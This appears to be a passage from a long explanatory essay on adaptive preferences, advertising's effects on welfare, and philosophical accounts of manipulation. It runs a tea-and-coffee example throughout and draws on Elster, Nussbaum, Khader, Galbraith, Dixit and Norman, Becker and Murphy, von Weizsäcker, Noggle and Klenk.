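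For Colburn, autonomy is deciding for oneself what is valuable and living accordingly. *Covert influence* undermines it. An influence is covert if it explains someone's preference only as long as they don't know about it. The fox can't think "these grapes are sour, and my only reason for thinking so is that I can't reach them". Once he realises that this is his only reason, he has to find another or give up the belief. The same is true of a cinema audience that wants ice cream because the management slipped single frames of it into the film. Character planning is never covert, because the person knows why they are doing it.

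This line is clearer than Elster's, and it applies to people who influence others as well as to obstacles like the vine. Suppose Ben tells Anna openly that he has removed coffee for good, and she teaches herself to like tea. Her new preference passes Colburn's test, although her options are as poor as if he had tricked her. That seems the right result about her preference. In this case Ben wronged her by removing the coffee, which the formal measures already count.

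Colburn admits that his argument will not persuade anyone who understands autonomy differently.

### People who never wanted the grapes

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum were concerned with people who report contentment despite severe deprivation. One of Sen's best-known examples is a health survey conducted near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Nearly half the widowers said their health was poor or indifferent, but only about one widow in forty did. Anyone who used these answers to allocate medical care would have favored the widowers, even though widows were among the most deprived people in the region.

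The fox wanted the grapes, tried to get them and then changed his mind. Somebody who has never had decent medical care, or seen anyone like herself receive it, may never have wanted it. Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, says that her list of central human capabilities contains many items that women over the ages have not wanted for themselves. In these cases there was no time before the constraint, so we can't appeal to what the person wanted then. A score based on someone's original goals would therefore register the fox's constraint but miss hers.

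Nussbaum concludes that some existing preferences are a bad basis for policy. She tries to limit the paternalism of this view by asking governments to secure *capability*, what people are able to do, without requiring them to use it. A woman who can go to school or take a job may still decline. This resembles Berlin's counting of open doors, except that Nussbaum also says which doors matter most. She concedes that her list of capabilities relies on an ideal of choice and critical reasoning that many people do not live by.

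Some of the people in these examples may not be content. Nussbaum describes Vasanti, a woman in an abusive marriage who seems to have thought that abuse was painful and bad but simply part of a woman's lot. Breakey objects that Vasanti is resigned to being abused but has not come to prefer it, since she hates it and has only given up hope of avoiding it. If he is right, her case poses no problem for a utilitarian, who can count her wish for the abuse to stop and reject her belief that the wish is irrelevant. Breakey suspects that the same is true of most of Sen's and Nussbaum's examples.

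That reply works for Vasanti but less well for wants that never formed, because a utilitarian can't count a woman's wish for schooling if she has never wished for it.

### Is there anything wrong with adapting?

Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* discusses the philosopher Serene Khader's 2011 book of the same title. Khader drops autonomy from the definition of adaptive preferences. In her account, a preference is adaptive if it is inconsistent with basic flourishing, it formed in conditions that don't favour flourishing, and we believe the person might be persuaded to change it after examining it and living in better conditions.

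By this definition, Anna's taste for tea isn't adaptive, no matter how Ben produced it, since nobody needs coffee to flourish. The fox's preference might be, since in La Fontaine's version he is nearly dying of hunger. Khader deliberately doesn't require that the bad conditions caused the preference, because she wants to avoid portraying people as mere victims of their circumstances. This makes her account a poor tool for measuring power, since a preference can meet all three conditions without anyone having influenced it. She intended it to help development workers decide when to step in.

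Other philosophers see nothing distinctively wrong with adaptive preferences. Donald Bruckner, whose defence of them Breakey takes up, judges a preference by whether the person would endorse it on reflection, not by how they acquired it. Breakey gives the example of Amy, whose parents forced her to play tennis as a child because they hoped to get rich from her talent. As an adult she loves the game and would be miserable without it. Stopping her from playing would harm her, whatever we think of her parents. Dale Dorsey takes a similar view in "Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring". On such a view, a preference may deserve less weight, but not because it is adaptive.

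Breakey adds that giving up a hopeless want can be good for people. It spares them futile attempts, disappointment, anxiety and the discomfort of wanting. It can even free them from other people's power. The Stoic Epictetus argued that whoever controls the things you want is your master. Everyone has given up some hopeless want. Nussbaum herself gives the example of children who wish they could fly and later accept that they can't.

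Bruckner's test works poorly for people who have been thoroughly conditioned. Friedman's obedient wife would endorse her obedience on reflection, because her upbringing shaped the standards she reflects with. One could require her to reflect with full information about other ways of living, but hardly anyone's preferences have passed such a test.

Breakey's most useful suggestion is that what people want can guide how we treat them without deciding which options everyone should have. Anna's acquired taste for tea is a good reason to serve *her* tea, but not to keep coffee off the form for the next person who joins the office. Her preference made sense given what she could get, and a newcomer with more options has no reason to copy it. This distinction answers a good part of Elster's question.

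### The charge of disrespect

Calling someone's preference adaptive can sound like saying that she doesn't know her own mind. Khader argues in *What Should Feminists Want from a Conception of Autonomy?* that this does practical damage. We normally defer to people about their own lives because we regard their decisions as theirs. If oppression makes people less autonomous by definition, we have less reason to defer to the oppressed than to anyone else.

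Khader's example is a teenage girl who leaves school to marry. An official who assumes that the girl has absorbed sexist values may try to raise her ambitions. But perhaps there are no decent jobs for girls who finish school, or the school is violent, and she has correctly judged that marriage is her only realistic way out of poverty. Forbidding the marriage without offering an alternative would make her worse off, and the official would never find out why she was leaving. Khader also points out that few people question the autonomy of a boy who grows up believing that men should earn money, though his upbringing has shaped him in the same way.

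Her solution is to criticise the conditions and to deliberate with the people who live in them about what would improve them. The book lists three mistakes that outsiders make. They treat a choice from bad options as if it showed what someone would want given better ones. They overlook trade-offs, as with a woman who risks HIV infection because she could lose her income and her safety if she refused her husband. And they mistake an unfamiliar way of life for a deprived one.

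The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews finds these mistakes illuminating but doubts the argument about autonomy. Telling people that their preferences aren't autonomous may be harmful or rude, but it doesn't follow that the preferences are autonomous. The reviewer also asks why we should call a preference adaptive if the person is choosing sensibly from bad options. Both objections seem right. The second leaves Khader's practical advice intact, since it is another reason not to infer what people want from what they choose.

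*Adaptive Preferences*, a survey of lay opinion about a woman who endures domestic violence, found that people often attribute adaptive attitudes in such a case. *Beyond Adaptive Preferences* (2021) questions an assumption behind such judgments, namely that people will naturally move away from subordination unless something imposed on them gets in the way.

### From contentment to constraint

A researcher who can see the order form can count the drinks on it and doesn't need to ask whether Anna is happy. Contentment matters as evidence when the options are hard to observe, or when the researcher wants to know whether the lack of options shaped what Anna wants.

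Take the hidden options first. Let $K$ mean that Anna is constrained, $F$ that she is free and $H$ that she says she is happy. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, gives

$$\frac{P(K\mid H)}{P(F\mid H)}=\frac{P(K)}{P(F)}\times\frac{P(H\mid K)}{P(H\mid F)}.$$

Contentment is a sign of constraint only if people are *more* likely to be content when constrained than when free, and there is usually no reason to expect that. Suppose half of all offices serve only tea and the rest offer a choice of drinks. If 60% of people are happy with the drinks in the tea-only offices and 90% are happy in the others, then learning that Anna, an office worker, is happy lowers the chance that she is constrained from 50% to 40%. If the same percentage are happy in both kinds of office, the chance stays at 50%. Adapting to having only tea may raise the share of people who are happy from 20%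 to 60% and still leave it below the 90% in offices with a choice.

A more specific report can be stronger evidence. Suppose 40% of people prefer tea when they can have either drink, and 70% do when they can't get coffee. If Anna says she prefers tea, the chance that she can't get coffee rises from 50% to 64%. Ten colleagues who all prefer tea would raise it above 99%, provided they formed their tastes independently. They may not have, since an office in a town of tea drinkers would also be unanimous, even with coffee available.

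Sen's widows are better evidence than contentment alone because we can check their answers about their health. If a medical examination found them as ill as the widowers, the difference between the two groups' answers would show that self-reports were misleading.

Now suppose the researcher knows that coffee is gone and wants to find out whether its absence explains Anna's taste. She follows 100 people, of whom 40 prefer tea and 60 prefer coffee. Ben withdraws coffee. A month later, 30 of the coffee drinkers prefer tea, and nobody has switched the other way. In a similar group that kept both drinks, 5 people switched in each direction, so the number who prefer tea is still 40.

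The withdrawal therefore accounts for 30 of the 70 people who now prefer tea. If the researcher attributes one of these 70 people's preference to the withdrawal, she has a 43% chance of being right. If she knows that the person used to prefer coffee, the chance rises to 83%, because only 5 of the 30 people who switched to tea would have done so anyway. She needs the second group to calculate either figure.

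The researcher can learn more by bringing coffee back. People who had discovered that they like tea would stay with it, while people with sour grapes would tend to return to coffee. This test has the same limits as Lukes's advice to watch what people do when power weakens. A quick return may only mean that people had been afraid, and an adapted taste may outlast the constraint. Collecting the answers anonymously would help rule out fear.

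### Does choosing something make people like it more?

Psychologists have been running experiments on a process close to sour grapes since 1956, when Jack Brehm introduced the *free-choice paradigm*. Participants rank a set of items, choose between two they ranked close together, and then rank the set again. The chosen item usually rises and the rejected one falls. Researchers call the combined movement *spread*. The usual explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding attitudes that clash with each other or with one's actions. People feel uncomfortable about having turned down something attractive, so they decide it wasn't so attractive.

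Chen and Risen proved in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010) that this design will show spread even if nobody's preferences change. Their proof assumes only that preferences partly guide both rankings and choices, and that rankings measure preferences imperfectly.

A child rates three fruits equally, picks an apple over a banana, and then chooses between the banana and a cherry. Ratings are rough, so she probably had a slight order of preference from the start. Of the six possible orders, three put the apple above the banana, and only one of those puts the banana above the cherry. She should therefore pick the banana about one time in three, even if her preferences never changed. In a 2007 study, four-year-olds picked the item they had earlier rejected 37% of the time. The researchers compared this with 50%, the rate they expected if choosing had no effect, and concluded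 that choosing had changed the children's preferences.

Chen and Risen then tested the problem directly by having eighty students rank fifteen art prints twice. Half of them chose between their seventh- and ninth-ranked prints before the second ranking, as usual, and the other half chose after it. The spread was 2.20 places in the first group and 1.75 in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The choice can't have changed the second group's rankings, because those students had not yet made it and did not know they would.

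In the second group, the 29 students who went on to choose their seventh-ranked print had moved it up 1.14 places relative to the ninth, while the 11 who went on to choose the ninth had moved it up 3.36 places relative to the seventh. Averaged over all 40 students, the two prints moved only about a tenth of a place relative to each other. But the standard method counts any movement towards the chosen print as positive, so the two movements add up to a spread instead of cancelling.

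In a second study, 100 students knew that they would receive the print they chose. Spread was 1.94 places for those who chose before the second ranking and 0.94 for those who chose after. About half of the apparent effect was therefore an artefact, since it appeared even in students who had not yet chosen. Choosing may have caused the rest, though the evidence was borderline ($p = 0.06$).

Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, simulated people whose true preferences never change. The simulated people still showed more spread after hard choices than after easy ones, a pattern psychologists had taken as support for dissonance. They also combined the four available results from studies that had dealt with this problem, measuring effects with Cohen's $d$, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of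 how much individuals vary). The combined effect was $d = 0.26$, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.42, compared with $d = 0.61$ in an earlier review of mostly uncorrected studies.

*Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) combined 43 studies with corrected designs and 2,191 participants, and found a larger effect of $d = 0.40$, with an interval from 0.32 to 0.49. It found no sign that unpublished studies that failed to find the effect explained the result. If scores follow a bell curve, a random person who has made a choice will show more spread than a random person from the comparison group about 61% of the time. The effect is real but too small to tell whether a particular person's preference has changed.

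The people in these experiments made choices, but the fox never chose to go without grapes. The best evidence on simply not getting something comes from the comparison groups. In the 2007 study, some children were given one item at random instead of choosing it. They later picked the item they hadn't received 53% of the time, so they had not turned against it. In another experiment that Izuma and Murayama describe, adults believed they were choosing between holiday destinations that flashed up too briefly to read, but the screen showed only nonsense letters. They came to like the destinations they thought they had chosen. When a computer made the choice for them, their liking didn't change.

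The effect in the holiday experiment was borderline, and missing out on a sticker or an imaginary holiday is very different from growing up without a school. But if the pattern holds more widely, Ben would change Anna's tastes more by getting her to pick tea herself than by crossing out coffee.

It is also unclear how long such changes last. One research team found an effect of choosing on the first day but reported no significant difference from the comparison condition when it retested its participants three years later.

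## How can welfare be judged when sellers shape what buyers want?

Economists usually infer that a purchase makes the buyer better off, because the buyer could have kept the money. The inference is weaker if the seller made the buyer want the product. Economists call a preference *endogenous* if it comes partly from the economic process it is used to judge. *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences* (von Weizsäcker, 2013) compares judging an economy by such preferences to measuring a table with a rod whose length depends on the table.

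### The dependence effect

*The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of Galbraith's *The Affluent Society* (1958), raised this problem against the view that rich countries should keep producing more because people still want more. Galbraith imagined a man whom demons attack every morning, making him crave silk shirts one day and chamber pots the next. If the demons come from nowhere, it makes sense to find him shirts and chamber pots. But if he bred the demons himself, and his efforts to satisfy them only stir them up, he might wonder whether he needs more goods or fewer demons.

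Galbraith thought that production creates wants in two ways. People see what their neighbours have and want it too, and companies advertise. A later edition of his book puts American spending on advertising in 1987 at about $110 billion, though he acknowledged that not all of it went on creating wants.

Suppose Anna wants ten things and has six of them. Factories then supply the other four, while advertisements give her four new wants. She now has ten of the fourteen things she wants, but four wants are still unsatisfied, as before. Galbraith called this dependence of wants on production the *dependence effect*. He concluded that we can no longer assume people are better off when a country produces more. They may be, but their eagerness to buy the products is weak evidence that they are.

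He also made the bolder claim that if advertising can create a want, that want is not very urgent. He pointed out that a hungry man doesn't need anyone to tell him he needs food.

### Hayek's reply

In *The 'Non Sequitur' of the 'Dependence Effect'* (1961), the economist Friedrich Hayek attacked the bolder claim that wants are unimportant if production creates them. He thought people are probably born wanting only food, shelter and sex, and learn to want everything else from the society around them. Nobody would want to read Jane Austen if nobody wrote novels, and schools deliberately give children a taste for literature. If the claim were true, he argued, literature, music and painting would have little value.

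This is a good answer to the bolder claim, but it still doesn't let us infer that people benefit from what they buy. Someone who defends literature can describe what it does for readers, without relying on the fact that people who learned to want novels now want them. Ben would need a similar reason to think his tea is good for Anna, beyond the fact that she buys it after he has persuaded her to.

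Hayek also argued that sellers influence wants without *determining* them, because each seller competes with all the others and buyers also learn from one another. He conceded that if a producer could deliberately determine what consumers will want, Galbraith's conclusions would have some validity. How much control a seller has therefore matters. Ben, who supplies all the drinks in Anna's office, has more control than a company with one brand on a crowded shelf.

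Competition also protects buyers less when the sellers all want the same thing. Rival tea companies promote different brands to Anna, but they all encourage her to drink tea. Steedman (2011), in *Advertising, Welfare Economics and Ethics*, mentions that the British hat industry once advertised hats in general, and that potato farmers, packers and processors jointly paid for a potato advertisement. Hayek was right that the combined efforts of all sellers are just one element of the environment in which people form their tastes, but that element could still be large.

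Bart Bronnenberg, Jean-Pierre Dubé and Matthew Gentzkow (2012) studied Americans who had moved within the country to see whether the shops, prices and advertisements around people have lasting effects on what they buy. People who live in the same place face the same ones, so differences between migrants and locals point to something the migrants brought with them. Migrants still favoured brands that were popular where they used to live, even decades later. The study shows that people's tastes depend on which products surrounded them earlier in life. It doesn't show how much of this effect sellers could deliberately cause, because family habits and years of buying the same brand also contribute.

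### Tastes before and tastes after

Suppose Anna would pay at most $20 for a certain teapot. Ben advertises it to her until she would pay $70, and she buys it for $50. She has gained $20 by her later tastes but lost $30 by her earlier ones. If the teapot cost Ben $25 to make and $10 to advertise, he has made $15. Together they have gained $35 by her later tastes but lost $15 by her earlier ones.

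In 1978, Avinash Dixit and Victor Norman looked for conclusions about welfare that hold whether one uses buyers' tastes from before the advertising or after it. They required only that one use the same tastes to judge the situations with and without the advertising.

Their argument is easiest to follow with a product that Anna already buys. Suppose that after buying $q$ kilos of tea in a year, she would pay up to $10-q$ dollars per kilo for a little more. Ben is the only seller, and each kilo costs him $2. His most profitable price is $6, and at that price she buys 4 kilos. Advertising then raises what she would pay to $12-q$ dollars per kilo, and his most profitable price rises to $7. Her *surplus* is what the tea is worth to her minus what she pays for it.

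| | Without advertising | With advertising |
|---|---|---|
| Kilos Anna buys | 4 | 5 |
| Price per kilo | $6 | $7 |
| Ben's profit before advertising costs | $16 | $25 |
| Anna's surplus by her earlier tastes | $8 | $2.50 |
| Anna's surplus by her later tastes | $16 | $12.50 |

Anna loses $5.50 by her earlier tastes and $3.50 by her later ones. Ben gains $9 minus the cost of the advertising. If the advertising costs $7, he gains $2, but together they lose $3.50 by her earlier tastes and $1.50 by her later ones. The two standards give opposite results only if the advertising costs between $3.50 and $5.50. Below $3.50, both show a combined gain.

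Much of Ben's gain comes from charging $1 more for the 4 kilos that Anna would have bought anyway. This moves money from her to him without creating anything. For a small increase in advertising, the change in total welfare $W$ by either standard is approximately

$$\Delta W \approx \Delta \Pi - Q\,\Delta P,$$

where $\Delta\Pi$ is the change in Ben's profit after he pays for the advertising, $Q$ is the amount Anna bought before, and $\Delta P$ is the rise in price. The standards differ only over the extra tea she buys, and for a small change this difference is negligible.

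Now suppose Ben has chosen the most profitable amount of advertising. If he advertised slightly less, he would lose almost no profit, but the price would fall and total welfare would rise. Dixit and Norman therefore concluded that a monopolist whose advertising raises prices always advertises too much, judged by either set of tastes. The evidence on whether advertising generally raises prices is mixed. If advertising lowers prices, the same formula implies that the monopolist advertises too little.

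Fisher and McGowan (1979), in *Advertising and Welfare*, objected to judging both situations by the same tastes. Without the advertising, Anna has her earlier tastes and a surplus of $8. With it, she has her later tastes and a surplus of $12.50, so on this comparison she has gained $4.50. This comparison includes the extra $2 that each of her first 4 kilos is now worth to her, which Dixit and Norman leave out.

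This extra value is real if the advertising told Anna something true about the tea or gave it a prestige she enjoys. But if Ben has only made her want it more, the comparison is flawed in the same way as the score that rose when somebody talked her into loving the cellar.

In an example from Steedman, with numbers added, Ben has 10 packets of tea and Anna has 20 biscuits. Anna values a packet at one biscuit, so they trade at that rate. Ben likes exactly one biscuit with each packet, so he exchanges 5 packets for 5 biscuits. If he first uses up a packet on promotion, after which Anna values each packet at two biscuits, he exchanges 3 packets for 6 biscuits.

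| | Ben has | Anna has | Worth to Anna, earlier tastes | Worth to Anna, later tastes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No promotion | 5 packets, 5 biscuits | 5 packets, 15 biscuits | 20 | 25 |
| Promotion | 6 packets, 6 biscuits | 3 packets, 14 biscuits | 17 | 20 |

Anna ends up with less tea and fewer biscuits, so she is worse off by any tastes that favour having more. By her earlier tastes, she would even have been better off keeping her 20 biscuits and not trading. But if each outcome is judged by her tastes at the time, as Fisher and McGowan propose, both are worth 20 biscuits to her, and the promotion seems not to have harmed her.

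Shapiro (1980), in *Advertising and Welfare*, found a different gap in Dixit and Norman's argument, which appears when there is more than one buyer. Suppose Ben has a single packet of a rare tea. Without advertising, Anna buys it for $5, all it is worth to her. Carl would value it at $9 but has never heard of it. If Ben advertises and Carl buys it for $8, the price rises, but the tea also goes to the person who values it more. Calculating welfare from only the total demand after the advertising leaves out this gain, because it counts the packet as going to Carl even without the advertising.

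The choice of standard can decide whether advertising is judged to benefit or harm society. Goddard, discussing a study of meat advertising in Australia, compared a Dixit–Norman estimate of consumers' losses with one that included the direct effect of advertising on their welfare. The first estimate was less than a tenth of the second, a difference large enough to turn a net benefit to society into a loss.

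A similar choice arises with products that people use out of habit. Hunt Allcott and co-authors (2020) paid some Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. Afterwards, these people put a lower price on using Facebook than others who had kept their accounts. So an economist who asks users what Facebook is worth to them will get a higher answer before such a break than after it. The later answer has the advantage of coming from people who have recently lived both with and without Facebook, but they may have adapted to doing without it, like Elster's fox.

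### Advertisements as goods

Becker and Murphy (1993), in *A Simple Theory of Advertising as a Good or Bad*, avoid choosing between earlier and later tastes by assuming that tastes never change. They treat an advertisement as another thing that people consume, and it makes the advertised product more attractive just as a film makes popcorn more attractive. This extends the approach of Stigler and Becker's *De Gustibus* (1977), which explains differences in behaviour without assuming differences in tastes.

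The theory separates two kinds of advertisement that have the same effect on sales. For example, Ben could advertise the $50 teapot in two ways. One advertisement makes owning it feel glamorous, and the other makes Anna ashamed of the teapot she has. The table gives the value to her of each combination, in dollars.

| | No advertisement | Glamorous | Shaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the new teapot | 0 | 0 | −30 |
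| With it, before paying | 20 | 70 | 40 |
| Most she would pay for it | 20 | 70 | 70 |
| Her final position at a price of $50 | 0 | 20 | −10 |

Both advertisements raise what she would pay for the teapot from $20 to $70, and she buys it either way. But the glamorous advertisement leaves her $20 better off than if she had never seen it, and the shaming one leaves her $10 worse off. We can't tell which has happened from her purchase, so Becker and Murphy look instead at her demand for the advertisement itself. She would pay up to $20 to see the glamorous one, while Ben would have to pay her at least $10 to look at the shaming one.

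By this test, many real advertisements are probably harmful. In Chicago Booth's article about the theory, *Accounting for Tastes*, Becker and Murphy explain that advertisements can increase sales by making people anxious, envious or guilty, just as unemployment and divorce can lead people to drink more. They regard television programmes as compensation for watching the advertisements. Becker adds that consumers' behaviour is in some ways easier to explain if many advertisements make them worse off.

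Quiggin (2006), in *Becker and Murphy on advertising*, argues that the theory supports Galbraith in most respects, though some people took it as a refutation of him. If people have to be paid to watch most advertisements, most advertisements are bad for them. Billboards are worse, because passers-by have to see them and get nothing in return. Quiggin proposes taxing billboards at rates comparable to what television stations charge advertisers.

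Quiggin also points out that the theory assumes people know their own tastes and are fully informed, so they can learn nothing from an advertisement. It also assumes they know how an advertisement will affect them. Without this last assumption the test fails, since Anna might happily watch the shaming advertisement if she didn't expect it to make her ashamed.

Economists can also too easily describe any influence as a good that people consume. If somebody conditions Anna to love the cellar, an economist could treat the conditioning as a good that makes cellars more enjoyable, and say that her tastes never changed. The economist could ask whether she would have paid for it, but she might refuse beforehand and be grateful afterwards. The economist would then still have to choose between her earlier and later tastes.

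### Improvements that don't go in circles

Von Weizsäcker accepts that tastes change and asks when people can still make progress by their own standards. In his 2013 model, a person's tastes depend on what they have been consuming. He calls preferences *adaptive* if getting used to something never turns a person against a change they wanted. If someone with adaptive preferences lives in Berlin and would rather live in Paris, they will still prefer Paris after moving there. This meaning is broader than Elster's use of the word and includes preferences that never change.

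He then defines an *improvement sequence* as a series of changes, each of which the person wants at the time. A sequence that can lead back to its starting point is hard to call progress. Suppose Anna wants coffee when she is used to tea, and tea when she is used to coffee. Ben could charge her for every exchange and return her to her first drink with less money. Her preferences are not adaptive, because getting used to each drink turns her against it.

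Adaptive preferences can also go in circles if there are only a few separate options. One of von Weizsäcker's examples works like this, with drinks in place of his letters:

| What Anna is used to | Her ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Tea | Coffee, tea, cocoa |
| Coffee | Cocoa, coffee, tea |
| Cocoa | Tea, cocoa, coffee |

A buyer might switch from tea to coffee, then to cocoa, then back to tea, without ever regretting her most recent switch. Von Weizsäcker proves that this can't happen if three further conditions hold: preferences are continuous, people always want more of each good, and a regularity condition limits how their preferences at different times can differ.

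He also gives a simpler argument that uses numbers for satisfaction. Let $U(x;h)$ be the value of $x$ to someone who is used to $h$, and assume that people enjoy a thing most when they are used to it. Along any improvement sequence $x_0, x_1, x_2, \dots$,

$$U(x_0;x_0) < U(x_1;x_0) \le U(x_1;x_1) < U(x_2;x_1) \le \dots$$

The value rises each time the person makes a change they want, and getting used to the change never lowers it, so the value can't return to where it began.

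Suppose that $U(x;h)=x-(x-h)^2$, where $x$ is how smoky Anna's tea is, from 0 to 3, and $h$ is the smokiness she is used to. She likes smokier tea but dislikes sudden changes. If she is used to plain tea, the smokiest tea is worth $3-9=-6$ to her, compared with 0 for plain, so she refuses it. But an increase of half a point is worth $0.5-0.25=0.25$, so she accepts. Once she is used to that, she accepts another half point, and after six steps she is drinking the smokiest tea, which is worth 3 once she is used to it. She would not take any step back. The smokiest tea is therefore better for her in von Weizsäcker's sense, even though she would have refused it at the start.

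In a comment on the theory, Vanberg notes that it implies a "limit" preference, a ranking that stays the same while a person's tastes change. One option ranks above another if an improvement sequence leads from the second to the first. In the example, smokier tea ranks above plainer tea. So under the theory, people's changing tastes are consistent only if something about them doesn't change.

Advertising makes welfare harder to judge. In the 2013 model, only a person's own past consumption affects their tastes. If Ben's advertisements can make Anna want tea, and a rival's can then make her want coffee, she can keep switching between the two, however well she adapts to each drink. In a 2024 book, von Weizsäcker extended the theory to imitation and advertising, and argued that the theory is consistent with allowing advertising in most cases.

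He also praises "preference entrepreneurs", who introduce products that most people would have voted against but later approve of. But people who adapt may also come to approve of a change for the worse. Suppose someone takes away Anna's smoky tea, and she gets used to plain. Plain tea is then worth 0 to her and the smokiest is worth −6, so she would call the change an improvement, even though it was a change for the worse by the theory's own ranking. An improvement sequence is therefore better evidence than approval after the fact, because it requires the person to want each step *before* taking it.

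### Choosing one's own tastes

In the theories so far, tastes are either fixed or something that happens to people. Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, let people choose them, by adopting worldviews that shape how they judge their experiences. A person choosing a new worldview considers how good life would seem under it, and also how good that life seems to them now. A simplified problem from the appendix by Bernheim and colleagues has a person with worldview $\alpha$ choose the worldview $\alpha'$ that maximises

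$$(1-\lambda)\,U(\alpha',z(\alpha'))+\lambda\,U(\alpha,z(\alpha')).$$

Here $z(\alpha')$ is what the person would do under the new worldview, and $\lambda$ is the weight on their current worldview. This weight depends on a trait Bernheim and colleagues call mindset flexibility.

Suppose Anna is a committed coffee drinker who values coffee at 10 and tea at 4. If she became a committed tea drinker, she would value tea at 12. Staying as she is gives her 10, while changing gives $12(1-\lambda)+4\lambda = 12-8\lambda$. She changes if $\lambda$ is less than 1/4.

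The formula combines earlier and later tastes instead of choosing between them. But $\lambda$ describes how Anna decides, so other people can't use it to judge how much weight her earlier tastes *ought* to have. Ben can also still affect her decision. If he convinces her that she would come to value tea at 12 when the true figure is 8, she may choose a change that she would have rejected at any $\lambda$ had she known the truth. Her mistake would then be a false belief, which other people can check.

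### Opportunity instead of satisfaction

Standard welfare economics infers people's preferences from their choices and uses them to measure welfare. Thoma (2020) explains that this approach assumes preferences are "integrated", Robert Sugden's term for consistent, stable and independent of context. Sugden would value people's *opportunity* to get whatever they might want, instead of measuring how well their preferences are satisfied. On this view, more opportunity is better for a person even if her tastes are inconsistent or change every week.

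This view is attractive partly because nobody has to decide which of Anna's tastes are really hers. Von Weizsäcker makes a related comparison with a secret ballot, in which every vote counts, whatever caused the voter to cast it.

But a measure of opportunity, like POWER, stays the same when an advertisement changes only what Anna wants, so it can't distinguish the glamorous advertisement from the shaming one. It does detect price rises, because Anna can obtain less with what she has when a kilo of tea goes from $6 to $7, or when a packet costs two biscuits instead of one. It can therefore detect the harm that Dixit and Norman emphasised without our having to choose which tastes to judge welfare by.

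One could also count people's opportunities to avoid influence. A television service that offers a version without advertisements would then score higher than one that doesn't, and a billboard on Anna's only route to work would lower her score. This would be an improvement, but it would show only whether she could have avoided Ben's advertising, not how it affected her.

Economists often avoid judging tastes because they don't want to tell people what is good for them. Steedman calls this caution defensible, but argues that economists do little to prevent paternalism by refusing to recognise that sellers spend resources on changing people's preferences. If Ben spends $10 to make Anna want a teapot, he has helped shape her preference, so an economist who doesn't ask where it came from isn't leaving the decision entirely to her.

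## What is manipulation, and how has it been measured?

Ben can get Anna to want a new teapot by showing her how well it pours, or by making her ashamed of the one she has. Most people would call only the second method manipulation. The philosopher Joseph Raz wrote that "manipulation, unlike coercion, does not interfere with a person's options" and instead perverts how the person reaches decisions or forms preferences. If he is right, a score that counts only options will miss manipulation.

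The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists ten everyday tactics that people call manipulative, including charm, exaggeration, guilt trips, nagging and making someone doubt her own judgement. Philosophers have not agreed on a definition that covers them all. Three of the proposed definitions lead to quite different measurements.

### Hidden influence, faulty states and indifference

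*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as covert influence that exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions. Influence is covert if the target isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. For example, patients seem more likely to choose an operation if they hear that 90% of people survive it than if they hear that 10% die, and a surgeon could use this to steer them without their noticing.

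Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, rejects the view that manipulation must be hidden, but explains that it is attractive because it separates manipulation from both persuasion and coercion. If Anna sees how Ben is trying to influence her and willingly goes along with it, it is hard to say what he has done wrong. If she goes along unwillingly, he seems to have coerced her.

Robert Noggle's account of manipulation focuses on the state of mind the manipulator tries to produce. He holds that beliefs should be true, emotions should fit the situation, and attention should go to whatever matters most for the choice. Manipulators try to make their targets fall short of these ideals, as Iago does when he fills Othello with false beliefs and unwarranted suspicions. Nagging is harder to explain this way because it needn't deceive anyone. In 2025 Noggle extended the account to cover it, arguing that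 people who give in to such pressure make a mistake too, because they act against their own better judgement.

Klenk's own proposal is that manipulators choose a method without caring whether it shows the target a reason to do what they want. Klenk first called this attitude carelessness, but changed the term to indifference in *Rethinking Manipulation* because "careless" suggested laziness, and many manipulators plan with great care. One example is people who share fake news to show which group they belong to. They may not want anyone to believe it, but they didn't choose it because it was true either.

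### A teacher, a friend and an advertiser

Anna's literature teacher wants her to love novels, says so, and points out what is good in them. This isn't manipulation on any of the three accounts. If the teacher also starts with the most exciting books without explaining why, and Anna doesn't notice, that influence is hidden, but it doesn't exploit a weakness in her reasoning. Liking an exciting book isn't a mistake, and the teacher chose those books because they show what novels have to offer. If being hidden were enough, much of any upbringing would be manipulation. Klenk notes that defenders of the hidden-influence view treat being hidden as necessary for manipulation, but not sufficient.

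Anna's friend Carl tells her that if she goes away for the weekend and misses his party, he will be miserable and it will be her fault. She knows what he is doing, but she feels terrible and cancels the trip. People commonly count guilt trips as manipulation, but on the hidden-influence view, Carl has not manipulated her. Defenders of the view can say that if she could have resisted, she acted on a bad reason, and if she couldn't, he coerced her. Klenk uses a similar case by Anne Barnhill as a counterexample to the view, in which a father stops his daughter's holiday by telling her how frightened her parents will be.

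Noggle's account implies that Carl manipulates Anna if the guilt is excessive, but philosophers differ on which standard decides that. Noggle's 1996 version used the influencer's own standard. The father in Barnhill's case sincerely thinks his daughter ought to feel very guilty, so by that version he isn't manipulating her, however unreasonable he is. Other philosophers use an objective standard, by which he may be manipulating her. Klenk thinks it matters why Carl said what he did. If Carl would have said anything that kept Anna at home, then on Klenk's account he manipulated her.

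Finally, Ben puts up a poster of friends laughing over tea. He writes underneath that the picture contains no information about the tea, and that he chose it because people who see it buy more. Anna reads this and still buys more tea. If she understands how the picture affects her, the influence isn't hidden, though she may have forgotten the poster by the time she is shopping. On Noggle's account, whether the poster is manipulative depends on whether the picture makes her overrate the tea or adds something she enjoys, as Becker and Murphy think advertisements can. On Klenk's account, it is manipulative because Ben chose the picture to increase sales and not to inform buyers, as his caption states.

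| | Hidden influence | Faulty mental state | Indifference to reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest teacher | No | No | No |
| Guilt-tripping friend | No | Yes, if the guilt is excessive | Yes, if he would have said anything that worked |
| Open advertiser | No, if Anna sees how it affects her | Yes, if she comes to overrate the tea | Yes |

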